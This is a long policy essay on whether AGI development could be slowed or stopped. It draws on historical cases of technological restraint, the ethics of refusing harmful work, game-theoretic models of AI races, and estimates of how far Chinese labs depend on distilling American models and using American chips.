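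*A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a reason to think that restraint by responsible scientists could be enough for some time. People who want to cause mass death cannot do all of the long, expensive basic research themselves, so they will probably fail if universities and companies don't do it for them. This argument is strong for terrorists but weaker for a state with its own laboratories, as the Soviet programme showed.

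The biologist Sebastian Oehm says in Roberts's *Mirror Microbes* that ordinary technological progress brings mirror life closer even if nobody is aiming for it. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota used non-living chemicals to assemble a synthetic cell that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. It was neither alive in the usual sense nor a mirror cell, but the same skills would help someone build one. The Straits Times reports that Amodei has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI model could also considerably shorten the time needed to create mirror life.

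Scientists therefore have to decide how far short of a mirror organism their work should stop. Society would lose almost nothing by banning the organism itself, which would have hardly any practical use, but it would lose a good deal by banning mirror molecules. Doctors already give dialysis patients a drug made almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one. The Straits Times article suggests that scrutiny should increase as research comes closer to a cell that can reproduce, but scientists have not agreed on where to stop.

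### Which restraints lasted

The 1974 moratorium and the 2014 funding pause allowed time to write rules. Both delayed work that most of the researchers expected to resume, and the government could use its grants to enforce the rules that followed. The rules written after Asilomar lasted far better than those of 2017, which the government has since replaced twice. Biologists broadly came to agree that recombinant DNA was safe enough, but they still disagree about whether making a virus more dangerous is ever worth the risk.

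Human cloning is the clearest example of lasting restraint in biology. Mirror bacteria may become another, but nobody can make them yet, so scientists have not had to hold back from something they can already do. The current American restriction on gain-of-function research has no planned end, but it is recent and governments may reverse it.

The Biological Weapons Convention and the norm against editing babies' genes both failed partly because violators worked in secret. The Soviet weapons programme needed tens of thousands of people, while He Jiankui needed a small team and a few willing couples. The Soviet programme undermined the treaty throughout its first decade and beyond, whereas He's experiment led China to tighten its laws and made other scientists more cautious.

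There could be other breaches that nobody has discovered. He Jiankui announced his own experiment, and the Soviet programme came to light largely because people inside it talked. A healthy cloned child whose parents kept quiet would be very hard to detect, so human cloning might already have happened without anyone outside knowing. Such a birth would have little effect beyond the family, but a single escaped mirror bacterium might be impossible to contain.

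Biology gives less evidence about whether people can refuse something that many badly want. Hardly anyone wanted human clones, and mirror bacteria offer almost no practical benefit. Embryo editing is likely to be a harder test, because investors back it, patients have a serious reason to want it, and the technique keeps improving.

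## Do the historical cases carry over to AI?

Sceptics about a slowdown often challenge its supporters to name one powerful, useful and profitable technology that the world has effectively banned in the last 150 years. Nuclear weapons don't qualify, because nine states have them, and human cloning doesn't either, because so few people wanted it. Thierry (2026), a climate researcher, posted a longer list of candidates on Bluesky in September, from the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer to supersonic flight. If Anyone Builds It's *Can a technology really be stopped?* points out more broadly that governments regulate almost everything, from uranium enrichment to hairdressing. Regulation alone does not meet the challenge, because regulating an activity, as American states do when they license hairdressers, does not necessarily stop it.

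The challenge is also slightly unfair. If people stop a technology early, nobody finds out how profitable it would have been, so a sceptic can always say it would have failed anyway. The best tests are therefore technologies that people were already using, or clearly could have used, when governments stepped in.

### Chemicals, lasers, aircraft and crops

The closest historical parallel is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the cheap, non-flammable gases that cooled almost every fridge. In 1974 chemists worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments phased them out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country eventually joined. Members agreed not to buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. Scientists could also detect cheating. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one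 banned CFC were rising. Other teams traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there took action.

Thierry points out that the companies selling CFCs said for years that no workable alternative existed, then found one once a ban was coming. Customers lost very little from the switch, because they wanted cold food and did not care which gas produced it. AGI has substitutes for some purposes. A hospital that wants better diagnoses, for example, could use a specialised AI system. But a company that wants to automate all its office work, or an army that wants to outthink its rivals, has no obvious alternative.

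Blinding lasers are a better example of rivals giving up a weapon. According to Thierry, in the 1990s China was marketing a laser designed to blind soldiers, and in 1995 it and the other major powers agreed to ban such weapons. The ban has no inspectors, yet no army is known to have used blinding lasers widely since. Armies gave up little, though, because they can usually shoot a soldier who is close enough to blind.

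Congress cut funding for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the government banned supersonic passenger flights over land because of the noise. Thierry notes that the ban has lasted 53 years and that the government is only now easing it, for jets quiet enough to pass a noise test. Britain and France built Concorde anyway, but the ban took away overland routes that might have made it profitable, and only 14 Concordes ever entered airline service. Losing a large market can evidently hold a technology back everywhere, although high fuel costs would have hurt Concorde in any case.

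Genetically modified (GM) crops dominate American farms, while regulation and public opposition have kept them marginal in Europe. Morrison (2025), writing in UnHerd, counts 26 countries with full or partial bans, including China and India. That count overstates the restraint, because nearly all of India's cotton is GM, China grows GM cotton too, and European livestock eat a great deal of imported GM soya. Still, Europeans turned down a profitable product for decades despite pressure from determined companies. *Efficacy of AI activism have we ever said no* uses this case to argue that the AI industry's lobbying can be beaten, since the makers of GM crops and nuclear power also lobbied hard.

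Europe could refuse GM crops on its own because a field of modified maize in Iowa has little effect on a farmer in France. But if Europe refused to build AGI, it would still be affected by whatever an American or Chinese AGI did.

### Temptations that people resisted

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looks for cases where someone might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. It excludes projects that people dropped because they would have lost money. The researchers collected candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then chose promising ones and recorded how much value people gave up and why. They have investigated nuclear power, solar geoengineering and a type of vaccine trial.

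AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares the use of nuclear power in countries that had access to much the same technology. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italy closed its four plants after a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and 94% of voters rejected a plan to build new ones in a 2011 vote. Germany decided to phase out its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and shut the last of them in 2023. By one estimate, closing half of Germany's plants added about $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The estimated benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was about $0.2 billion a year.

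The United States never banned nuclear power, but builders finished only two of the reactors they started after 1978. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts blames increasingly strict safety rules, especially ones that changed during construction. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand probably mattered too, so restraint does not explain the whole decline. Construction also continued abroad, with China and India each building at least ten reactors when AI Impacts wrote.

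Building fewer reactors also slowed improvement. The cost of a technology usually falls by a roughly constant fraction each time total production doubles, because builders learn from practice. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that reactors were getting cheaper in this way until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants. Nuclear power then stayed expensive, which gave people another reason not to build more plants. AI may not follow this pattern, because a developer can keep improving a model without releasing it.

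Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by putting fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' geoengineering study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. For any one large country, though, the net gain would be only about $10 billion a year. Scientists published only one or two papers a year on the subject until 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. In 2009 they published more than 50.

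Outdoor experiments have been harder to arrange. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, funders listen to them, and environmental groups campaign against individual tests. Two teams planned experiments after 2010, but neither went ahead. This opposition is part of the reason nobody has tested the technique, and governments then decline to use it because it is untested.

In April 2022, a start-up called Make Sunsets ignored the norm and released balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Baja California, hoping they would burst and start cooling the planet, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. More than two years later, Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) still described the field as limited to modelling and a handful of small outdoor experiments. A few balloons make no measurable difference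 to the climate, so others could keep holding back after one company broke the norm.

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought COVID vaccines more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. Nobody ran one for a COVID vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. The group says this is because people blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong, but not for the deaths while they wait. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the similar example of the American drug regulator, which barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year.

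AI Impacts concludes that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, particularly when regulations back them up, and that scientists have unusual influence early in a technology's development. It is less confident that this applies to AI, which already has a large body of research and many people who have built careers on it. Its biggest doubt about its cases is whether the people who held back had much to gain from going ahead. Society would have gained enormously from earlier COVID vaccines, but Pfizer might not have earned much more by selling them a month sooner. AI companies, by contrast, clearly expect to keep a good share of the value they create.

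The researchers also chose their cases by looking for successful restraint, so the cases can show that restraint happens but not how often. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs, GM crops and nine other plausible examples that the group has not investigated.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Advocates of restraint have sometimes used a more dramatic example, Japan's reported abandonment of firearms. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that this had happened. The Japanese took up the gun in 1543 and improved it, and by 1575 it had proved superior to the sword. But after 1637, according to Kirkus Reviews' summary of the book, they "turned their backs on guns for over 200 years". Maas's survey for Verfassungsblog also lists a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers.

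Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* that Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account. An order of 1588 told villagers to hand over their weapons, but its main purpose was to stop them from carrying swords, which marked out the warrior class. Villagers kept guns for hunting and for protecting crops from boar and deer. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, the number of guns held by villagers rose from 1,630 in 1634 to 2,173 in 1641, when Perrin thought guns were disappearing. In the Matsumoto domain, villagers had more than 1,000 guns in 1687 and the warriors had 200.

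Perrin was right that Japanese gunmaking declined. The shoguns restricted it, and by the end of the seventeenth century gunsmiths were making far fewer weapons. But Japan was at peace and largely closed to foreigners, so its rulers had no enemy to arm against. In a mostly friendly review, *A Giant Step Back*, the historian Watt (1979) could not see how the episode proved Perrin's claim that a no-growth economy can be prosperous and civilised. Even if Perrin's whole account of the guns were correct, it would be weak evidence about AGI, because AGI developers have many rivals.

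### Missing records and generous counting

Maas has compiled a list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. He rates them subjectively on how strong the restraint was and how well each case carries over to AGI, and he says many need much more analysis. The cases in his published survey include a Soviet plan for an early kind of internet, which a committee cancelled, and the flying shuttle, a simple weaving device that appeared only in 1733, after people had been weaving for five thousand years. The shuttle is good evidence that useful inventions can come very late, but not of restraint, because nobody decided against it.

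Maas notes that people mostly forget the weapons that nobody built, which may leave only a few documents in an archive, so restraint looks rarer than it was. People who do find such a project tend to assume that it was unworkable and that governments "would have raced for it if they thought there was a chance". By that reasoning, no cancelled project could count as restraint, because people would treat the cancellation itself as proof that the project was unworkable.

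Advocates can make the opposite mistake and count commercial failures as moral choices. Morrison lists Concorde, which he says airlines retired after a fatal crash, and the moon bases planned in the Apollo era. Nobody rejected either project on principle. Concorde returned to service after the crash, and airlines retired it in 2003 as passenger numbers fell and maintenance costs rose. The moon bases ran out of funding.

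Some of Maas's examples are open to the same objection. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars and to drivers' wish to go touring, but the batteries of the time also held very little energy. In the 1960s the American government put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, then abandoned the project, and communications satellites soon did the job better. Maas accepts that cost, political infighting and doubts about feasibility explain many of his cases, and he finds that treaties, public opinion or genuine concern about risks played a part in only a few.

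The few historical cases that bear on AGI are those in which people abandoned a project even though they expected to gain by continuing. Archives may well record many more abandoned projects, but only those of this kind would help the case for a slowdown.

### How AGI compares

Restraint seems much harder to maintain when someone would gain a lot by breaking it, or when the work pays for itself before it is finished. It is easier when few people could do the work, inspectors can see it, substitutes exist and the public dislikes it. The ratings below are rough, and those for AGI are the least certain.

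| Case | Gain to whoever defects | Profit from intermediate steps | Capable actors | Visibility to inspectors | Substitutes | Public aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Small | High | Many companies | Good, from air samples | Good | Strong once people knew of the ozone hole |
| Blinding lasers | Small | Some, from other military lasers | Several states | Poor | Good: ordinary weapons | Strong |
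| Nuclear weapons | Large | Low | Dozens of states | Fairly good | Partial: an ally's protection | Strong |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Low until a plant runs | Dozens of states | Very good | Good: coal, gas, wind, solar | Strong in some countries |
| GM crops in Europe | Moderate | High | Many companies | Good, from genetic tests | Good: ordinary crops | Strong |
| Solar geoengineering | Moderate | Very low | Dozens of states | Very good at full scale | Partial: cutting emissions | Strong |
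| AGI | Possibly very large | High | A few companies, perhaps many later | Good for data centres, poor for what runs in them | Partial: specialised AI | Mixed |

Maas is fairly pessimistic that AI could be restrained in the same way. In the cases where a single country or organisation held back, it helped if the project was long, had an uncertain payoff, produced nothing to sell along the way, was controlled by one institution, or was disliked by the public. He judges these features absent or weaker for AI, and adds that AI lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible. The American government could cancel its nuclear-powered missile because it owned the whole project and couldn't sell an unfinished missile. AI companies compete with one another, and each can sell the models it builds on the way to AGI. Maas was writing in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came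 out. Public aversion to AI has probably grown since then, but investment in it has grown too.

The usual reply is that AI depends on scarce chips. Thierry points out that only a handful of companies make the advanced chips that frontier models need, and that the United States already restricts which countries can buy them. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how governments could prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, and track chip production so that new chips went only to those centres. AGI would then resemble nuclear weapons more than software, because governments could control it through chips much as they control nuclear weapons through enriched uranium.

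That is probably the best advantage AGI has over most of the other cases. But as AI Impacts notes, a data centre training an AI model can look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a half-built nuclear power station is unmistakable. The advantage also lasts only as long as building AGI takes a great many chips.

Even a well-monitored system needs countries to agree to it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers mostly treat the failed Baruch Plan as a warning. One lesson they draw is that rivals will consider a proposal unfair if it locks in one country's lead, and freezing AI at today's levels would probably lock in the United States' lead. More hopefully, the review also finds that a dramatic new technology can briefly make governments willing to consider ambitious proposals they would normally dismiss.

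Restraint might also have to be much more effective for AGI than for earlier technologies. With most technologies, the danger grows with the amount in use. Someone worried about nuclear waste, for example, would consider two power stations about twice as bad as one. If a single AI system could threaten everyone, as AI Impacts warns, then norms and rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power would not be enough. The norm against geoengineering survived Make Sunsets' balloon launches because they had almost no effect, whereas a single company that built AGI in defiance of a ban might have a very large one.

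The sceptic is therefore right that nobody has permanently stopped, worldwide, a technology that promised a decisive advantage to whoever built it. But very few technologies have promised that, and people seriously tried to prevent hardly any of them in advance, so the record is too thin to show that it can't be done. There is much stronger evidence that technologies can be delayed. Kevin Kelly, who thinks bans are futile in the long run, writes in *The Futility of Prohibition* that they "are in effect postponements", and a postponement is all that many supporters of a slowdown want. Useful technologies can be late even when nobody opposes them. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

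Grace also questions whether AGI would tempt anyone who understood it to be as dangerous as some researchers fear. A machine that would probably destroy its makers has no commercial value to them, and they would build it only by mistake. If she is right, much depends on what governments and companies believe about AGI, and those beliefs could change. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* similarly argues that policymakers do not know that AGI will bring enormous gains, only that someone is telling them so. A commenter replied that many governments have already put AI at the forefront of their national strategies. Most of them currently seem to believe in the gains more firmly than in the danger.

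## Does it matter if one developer or country stops and others go on?

An AI researcher who thinks AGI is dangerous may keep working on it anyway, reasoning that the company would otherwise hire someone else. Governments reason similarly about rival countries. Both rely on the third premise of the "cannot be uninvented" argument, that one party's restraint changes nothing that matters. The researcher uses this premise as a moral excuse, while a government uses it as a prediction about what rivals will do and how badly it will fare if they go on alone.

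### The scientist who takes the job

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the moral excuse in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same. He still takes the excuse seriously, because he thinks people should judge acts mainly by their consequences, and here the consequences seem the same either way.

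Some versions of the excuse fail because they rely on counting a small harm as no harm. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village at lunchtime, each taking one villager's bowl of 100 beans. A week later, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit feels innocent, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which he calls the principle of divisibility. It applies to harms that come in degrees, and not to cases like an election, where an extra vote for a candidate who is winning by thousands changes nothing.

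AI progress is mostly a matter of degree. If 1,000 researchers together bring a dangerous system forward by a year, each brings it forward by almost nine hours on average. Nobody would notice nine hours, but by Glover's principle each researcher is responsible for a thousandth of whatever harm comes from losing that year. But this doesn't answer the chemical weapons scientist, whose refusal prevents none of the harm if his replacement would do exactly the same work.

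Glover answers the scientist by pointing to the side effects of refusing. Someone who turns the job down can do useful research instead, which the other applicants might not have done. An open refusal also makes the work a little less respectable and lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. These effects can build on themselves, a process Glover calls a spiral. A small political party that loses votes looks less worth voting for, so it loses more, and in the same way each refusal might make the next one easier. Joseph Rotblat could hardly start a spiral, because he left Los Alamos without telling his colleagues why, but the AI company employees who publicly called for a slower pace in 2026 had a better chance.

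Side effects are not always decisive. Glover admits that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job prospects might be right to accept the job. Leading AI researchers are rarely in that position, because other employers want them. A company that loses one may also have to wait for a replacement or hire someone less able.

Many people would object to the job even if refusing it had no effect, because they do not want to be complicit. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Nobel lecture in which the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn accepted that the lie might triumph in the world, "But not through me" (the wording in the Solzhenitsyn Center's *The Atlantic reprints the Nobel Lecture*). Glover tests the principle on a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a traveller comes across soldiers about to shoot 20 prisoners. If he shoots one himself,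 the soldiers will free the rest. Williams thought it was not obvious that he should accept. Glover replies that other people would die so that the traveller could avoid killing. We can admire a man who cannot bring himself to shoot and still think he chose wrongly.

That reply has much less force against someone who refuses to work on AGI. If a replacement would do the same work, refusing makes nobody else worse off, so even a slight dislike of complicity would be reason enough to refuse. The hard case is a researcher who believes she makes her company safer by staying. She is more like the traveller, because if she is right, her leaving would make other people worse off.

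Another objection concerns fairness. Glover thinks it is unfair to stop helping when that makes the work harder for others, as when one of several people pushing a car gives up. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), lecture notes on Glover's essay, answers that people who care about fairness think everyone should do their part even when nobody else is burdened. A company that continued the research while its rivals held back would act unfairly on either view, because it would take customers from them while benefiting from their caution.

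### When does racing pay?

The strategic claim depends on what each side stands to gain or lose. Grace works through some simple games in which two countries, A and B, each have ten units of wealth. Racing to build a powerful weapon costs one unit, and if only one country builds it, that country takes everything the other has. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's.

**An ordinary arms race**

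| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

Country A does better by racing whether or not B does. It gets 9 instead of 0 if B stops, and −1 instead of −10 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and end up worse off than if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that whenever anyone races, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs both countries everything they have.

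**A race that may destroy both sides**

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A races** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

If A races alone, it has an equal chance of gaining or losing ten units and gives up one unit either way, so it loses one unit on average. It therefore does better to stop if B also stops. But if B races, A should race too, because it gets −6 by racing and −10 by stopping. The same is true for B, so each country does best by doing what the other does.

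Grace argues that AI is closer to this risky race than to the ordinary arms race if it poses a substantial risk of destroying the world. Her numbers imply that racing against a country that has stopped is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 45%. Above 90%, racing isn't worthwhile even if the other country is racing. Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, and these thresholds depend heavily on them. If a disaster cost each side 100 units instead of ten, which is closer to what people mean by extinction, a 9% risk would be enough to make racing alone worse than stopping.

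For both sides to stop, the leaders of each would have to believe that a disaster is reasonably likely and that it would harm the winner of the race as much as the loser. They would also have to believe that the other side agrees, and be able to tell whether it has really stopped. Two governments that both understood the danger could still race because neither trusted the other.

The game also treats one racer as just as dangerous as two, but a country that joins a race probably adds to the danger by leaving everyone less time for safety work. Suppose a disaster means a loss of 100 units, and the risk of one is 50% if B races by itself. If A's joining raised that risk to 55%, A would do better to stay out, even though B might then take all its wealth.

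Grace considers a reply from people who favour racing. If there is some hope of surviving, and the rival would use its power badly, then even a small chance of beating it might be worth a great deal. She built a more detailed model to test this and found a case where racing is still the wrong choice. In her example, an unsafe AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival is racing as fast as it can and might misuse its victory, and a player that puts all its effort into safety has no chance of winning. That player should still do so, because half of its safety work also benefits the rival, and a victory by a fairly safe rival is better than an unsafe victory of its own. This result depends on the rival using the safety research. Grace claims only that it is far from obvious whether going faster helps.

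Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, instead question the value of winning. The case for racing usually assumes that AGI would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. They point out that a rival facing defeat could steal the model's weights, sabotage the data centre or even bomb it. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as when neither side races, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but with these payoffs racing is still just as good as stopping if the rival stops and better if the rival races, so a government that fears its rival will race would still race.

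They argue more persuasively that the rival's choice is not fixed. A country that races gives its rival a reason to race too, so the belief that a race is inevitable could bring one about. In 2025, they did not think the world was yet in a true race to AGI, because governments were investing little in frontier systems and many companies published their model weights.

An experiment supports their worry about this kind of feedback. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more at first but built up a risk of disaster, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Unsafe choices came from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, not just from participants' appetite for risk. However, the risk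 fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment is better evidence about how people behave when they are losing than about a race that endangers everyone.

### Fewer racers and narrower leads

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a formal model of several teams competing to create the first powerful AI. It has five parts:

- Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, *μ*.
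- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
- The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's *s*.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

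Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but its victory is also more likely to end in disaster. These effects balance at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is their hostility to one another. If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. It rises to 67% with three teams and 80% with five. If the two teams are half as hostile (*e* = 0.5), they take full precautions and there is no disaster.

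In the model, more teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. The danger is greatest when the teams differ little in skill (a small *μ*), because taking risks then becomes the main way to win.

Information also raises the risk of disaster, a result that *Racing to the precipice* calls surprising. If every team knows every team's capability, the leading team can stay ahead only by keeping its safety level at or below its lead divided by the enmity. Above that level, the team behind would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake, so a leader with a close rival cuts its own safety. With two teams and *μ* and *e* both at 1, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is 67%, compared with 50% when the teams know nothing.

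One team's restraint can matter in this model. If one of three equally hostile teams drops out before anyone knows who is ahead, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50%. But if capabilities are known and the leader slows down rather than dropping out, the slowdown may increase the danger. A leader with a lead of 0.4 and maximum enmity accepts a 60% chance of disaster, and if it lets its lead shrink to 0.1, the chance rises to 90%. This is the logic behind Shulman's objection that an American slowdown alone would tighten the race.

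The teams in the model cannot wait, share safety research or agree to rules. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes a later model in which players can wait until they understand the technology better, and a player that starts behind can overtake by luck. Real races also include teams that would not respond to anyone's restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It warns that the least cautious of them might determine the outcome. But most of these programmes have no realistic chance of finishing first, so the choices of the few leading companies matter far more than the number 72 suggests.

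### How much does China rely on American progress?

The usual fear is that if the United States slowed down, China would continue at the same speed and take the lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, examined this in December 2026 and estimated that Chinese laboratories were about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work.

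ChinaTalk compares Chinese AI companies to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader, where there is less wind. They can read about techniques that American companies have already tested, instead of paying for all the failed experiments themselves. They can also buy training data and practice tasks a few months later for a fraction of the price. Spies might also steal research secrets or model weights.

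The best-known form of following is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The weaker model can learn from these answers how to solve problems it could not yet solve alone. In September, Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's architecture.

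American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates from past trends that this advantage should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. The actual gap in released models is about half that, and the institute estimates that distillation accounts for around six and a half months of the difference.

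The same figures suggest how much a limit on American compute would shorten the American lead. Going from two to sixteen takes three doublings, so if each adds about the same amount to the lead, each adds a little over three months. American laboratories could then give up half their compute and lose only about three months of their lead.

### How long would an American pause delay the frontier?

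Suppose American companies stopped improving their models for a year. At the recent pace of progress, the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones. If Chinese companies kept up their speed without help, they would catch up in about seven months and be about five months ahead when the Americans resumed. Chinese companies would then have the best models in the world, and each advance would come about seven months later than it would have without the pause.

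If Chinese companies instead depend on following American ones, the pause would delay the frontier by the full year. They could use existing American models to close nearly all of the gap, but they would have no newer American models to distil. Their own work would take them past the American models only after about 13 and a half months, and the American companies would have resumed by then.

| American pause | Delay to the world frontier if China needs no help | Delay if China depends on following |
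|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 7 months | about 13½ months |

These are simple calculations from the estimates above, and they assume that everyone otherwise keeps to the recent pace. In all of them an American pause delays progress at the frontier, so it would make a difference, but the United States would lose most or all of its lead. After a year's pause it would be almost level with China even if Chinese companies had relied on following American work, because they would have spent the year catching up with American models that were not improving.

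A country that slows down loses less of its lead than one that stops. If American companies went at half speed for a year, they would make six months of progress. Chinese companies going at full speed without help would still be about a month behind them at the end.

ChinaTalk also considers what would happen if American companies kept building models but released each one six months later. Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from each model, so the gap might hardly change. But ChinaTalk acknowledges that delaying releases does not slow research inside the laboratories.

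If a single company stopped, it would delay the frontier much less than if a country did, because the company's American rivals are close behind. As Rodriguez points out, if OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. If a competitor had AI that could do all the work of AI research, that competitor might make several months' progress in the same time. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. So when one company stops alone, the premise is nearly right about the timing of AGI, although the company's example might still influence others.

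### How reliable are the estimates?

ChinaTalk acknowledges several weaknesses in these estimates. Epoch AI, the research group that estimated the seven-month gap, dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. ChinaTalk would therefore add about two months to the lead. The figure for distillation relies on scarce evidence, including experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model, and other estimates vary a good deal. The figure also leaves out other ways of learning from the leaders, so the full benefit of following could be larger than six and a half months.

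Chinese companies might also need less help than compute figures suggest, if scarcity has taught them to use chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts this because companies with more chips can run more experiments, and American laboratories can copy Chinese improvements.

New restrictions are testing how much China depends on American models and chips. To prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output, Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and try to block suspicious users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has reduced the data distillers collect by 90–99%. But resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and a developer who uses a model to write software can see the code it produces and the steps it takes. A Chinese company can run that code to check it, then train its own models on whatever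 works.

In November, the United States also began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times reports that safeguards against distillation have helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, and that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. These claims come from anonymous sources, but they fit the view that Chinese companies depend heavily on distillation and overseas computing. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that blocking distillation mainly affects the later stages of training, and so delays intermediate releases. Losing remote chips would do more damage to the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would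 be critical in showing whether China's own chips can sustain such runs.

If these restrictions work, they would strengthen the case for a slowdown by giving American companies a larger lead, and so more time for caution. But they would also weaken it, because an American slowdown would do less to hold back Chinese companies that had already lost access to American models and chips.

### Would a slowdown hand the lead to an authoritarian state?

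Opponents of a slowdown think the United States' lead over China is too valuable to give up. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, as saying that the lead was only six to nine months, so "every month counts". TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Even Amodei fears what would happen if China took the lead.

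This fear is reasonable. A government that censors its citizens and imprisons its critics could use AGI to watch everyone and make its rule permanent. If AGI gave it a decisive advantage, later elections or uprisings might be unable to undo that. Someone who thinks this outcome is almost as bad as extinction has very high enmity, in the Armstrong model's terms, and will accept a great deal of risk to prevent it.

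But the argument is strongest if whoever builds AGI can control it. If American companies won the race with a system they could not control, the American government would not be the one using the system's power. A lead also gives little advantage if the other side can steal the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which the leading AI companies generally reach only the second or third level, while keeping out the most determined state spies would require the fifth. A government that feared a Chinese lead would therefore have good reason to improve security first, even if that slowed its own companies.

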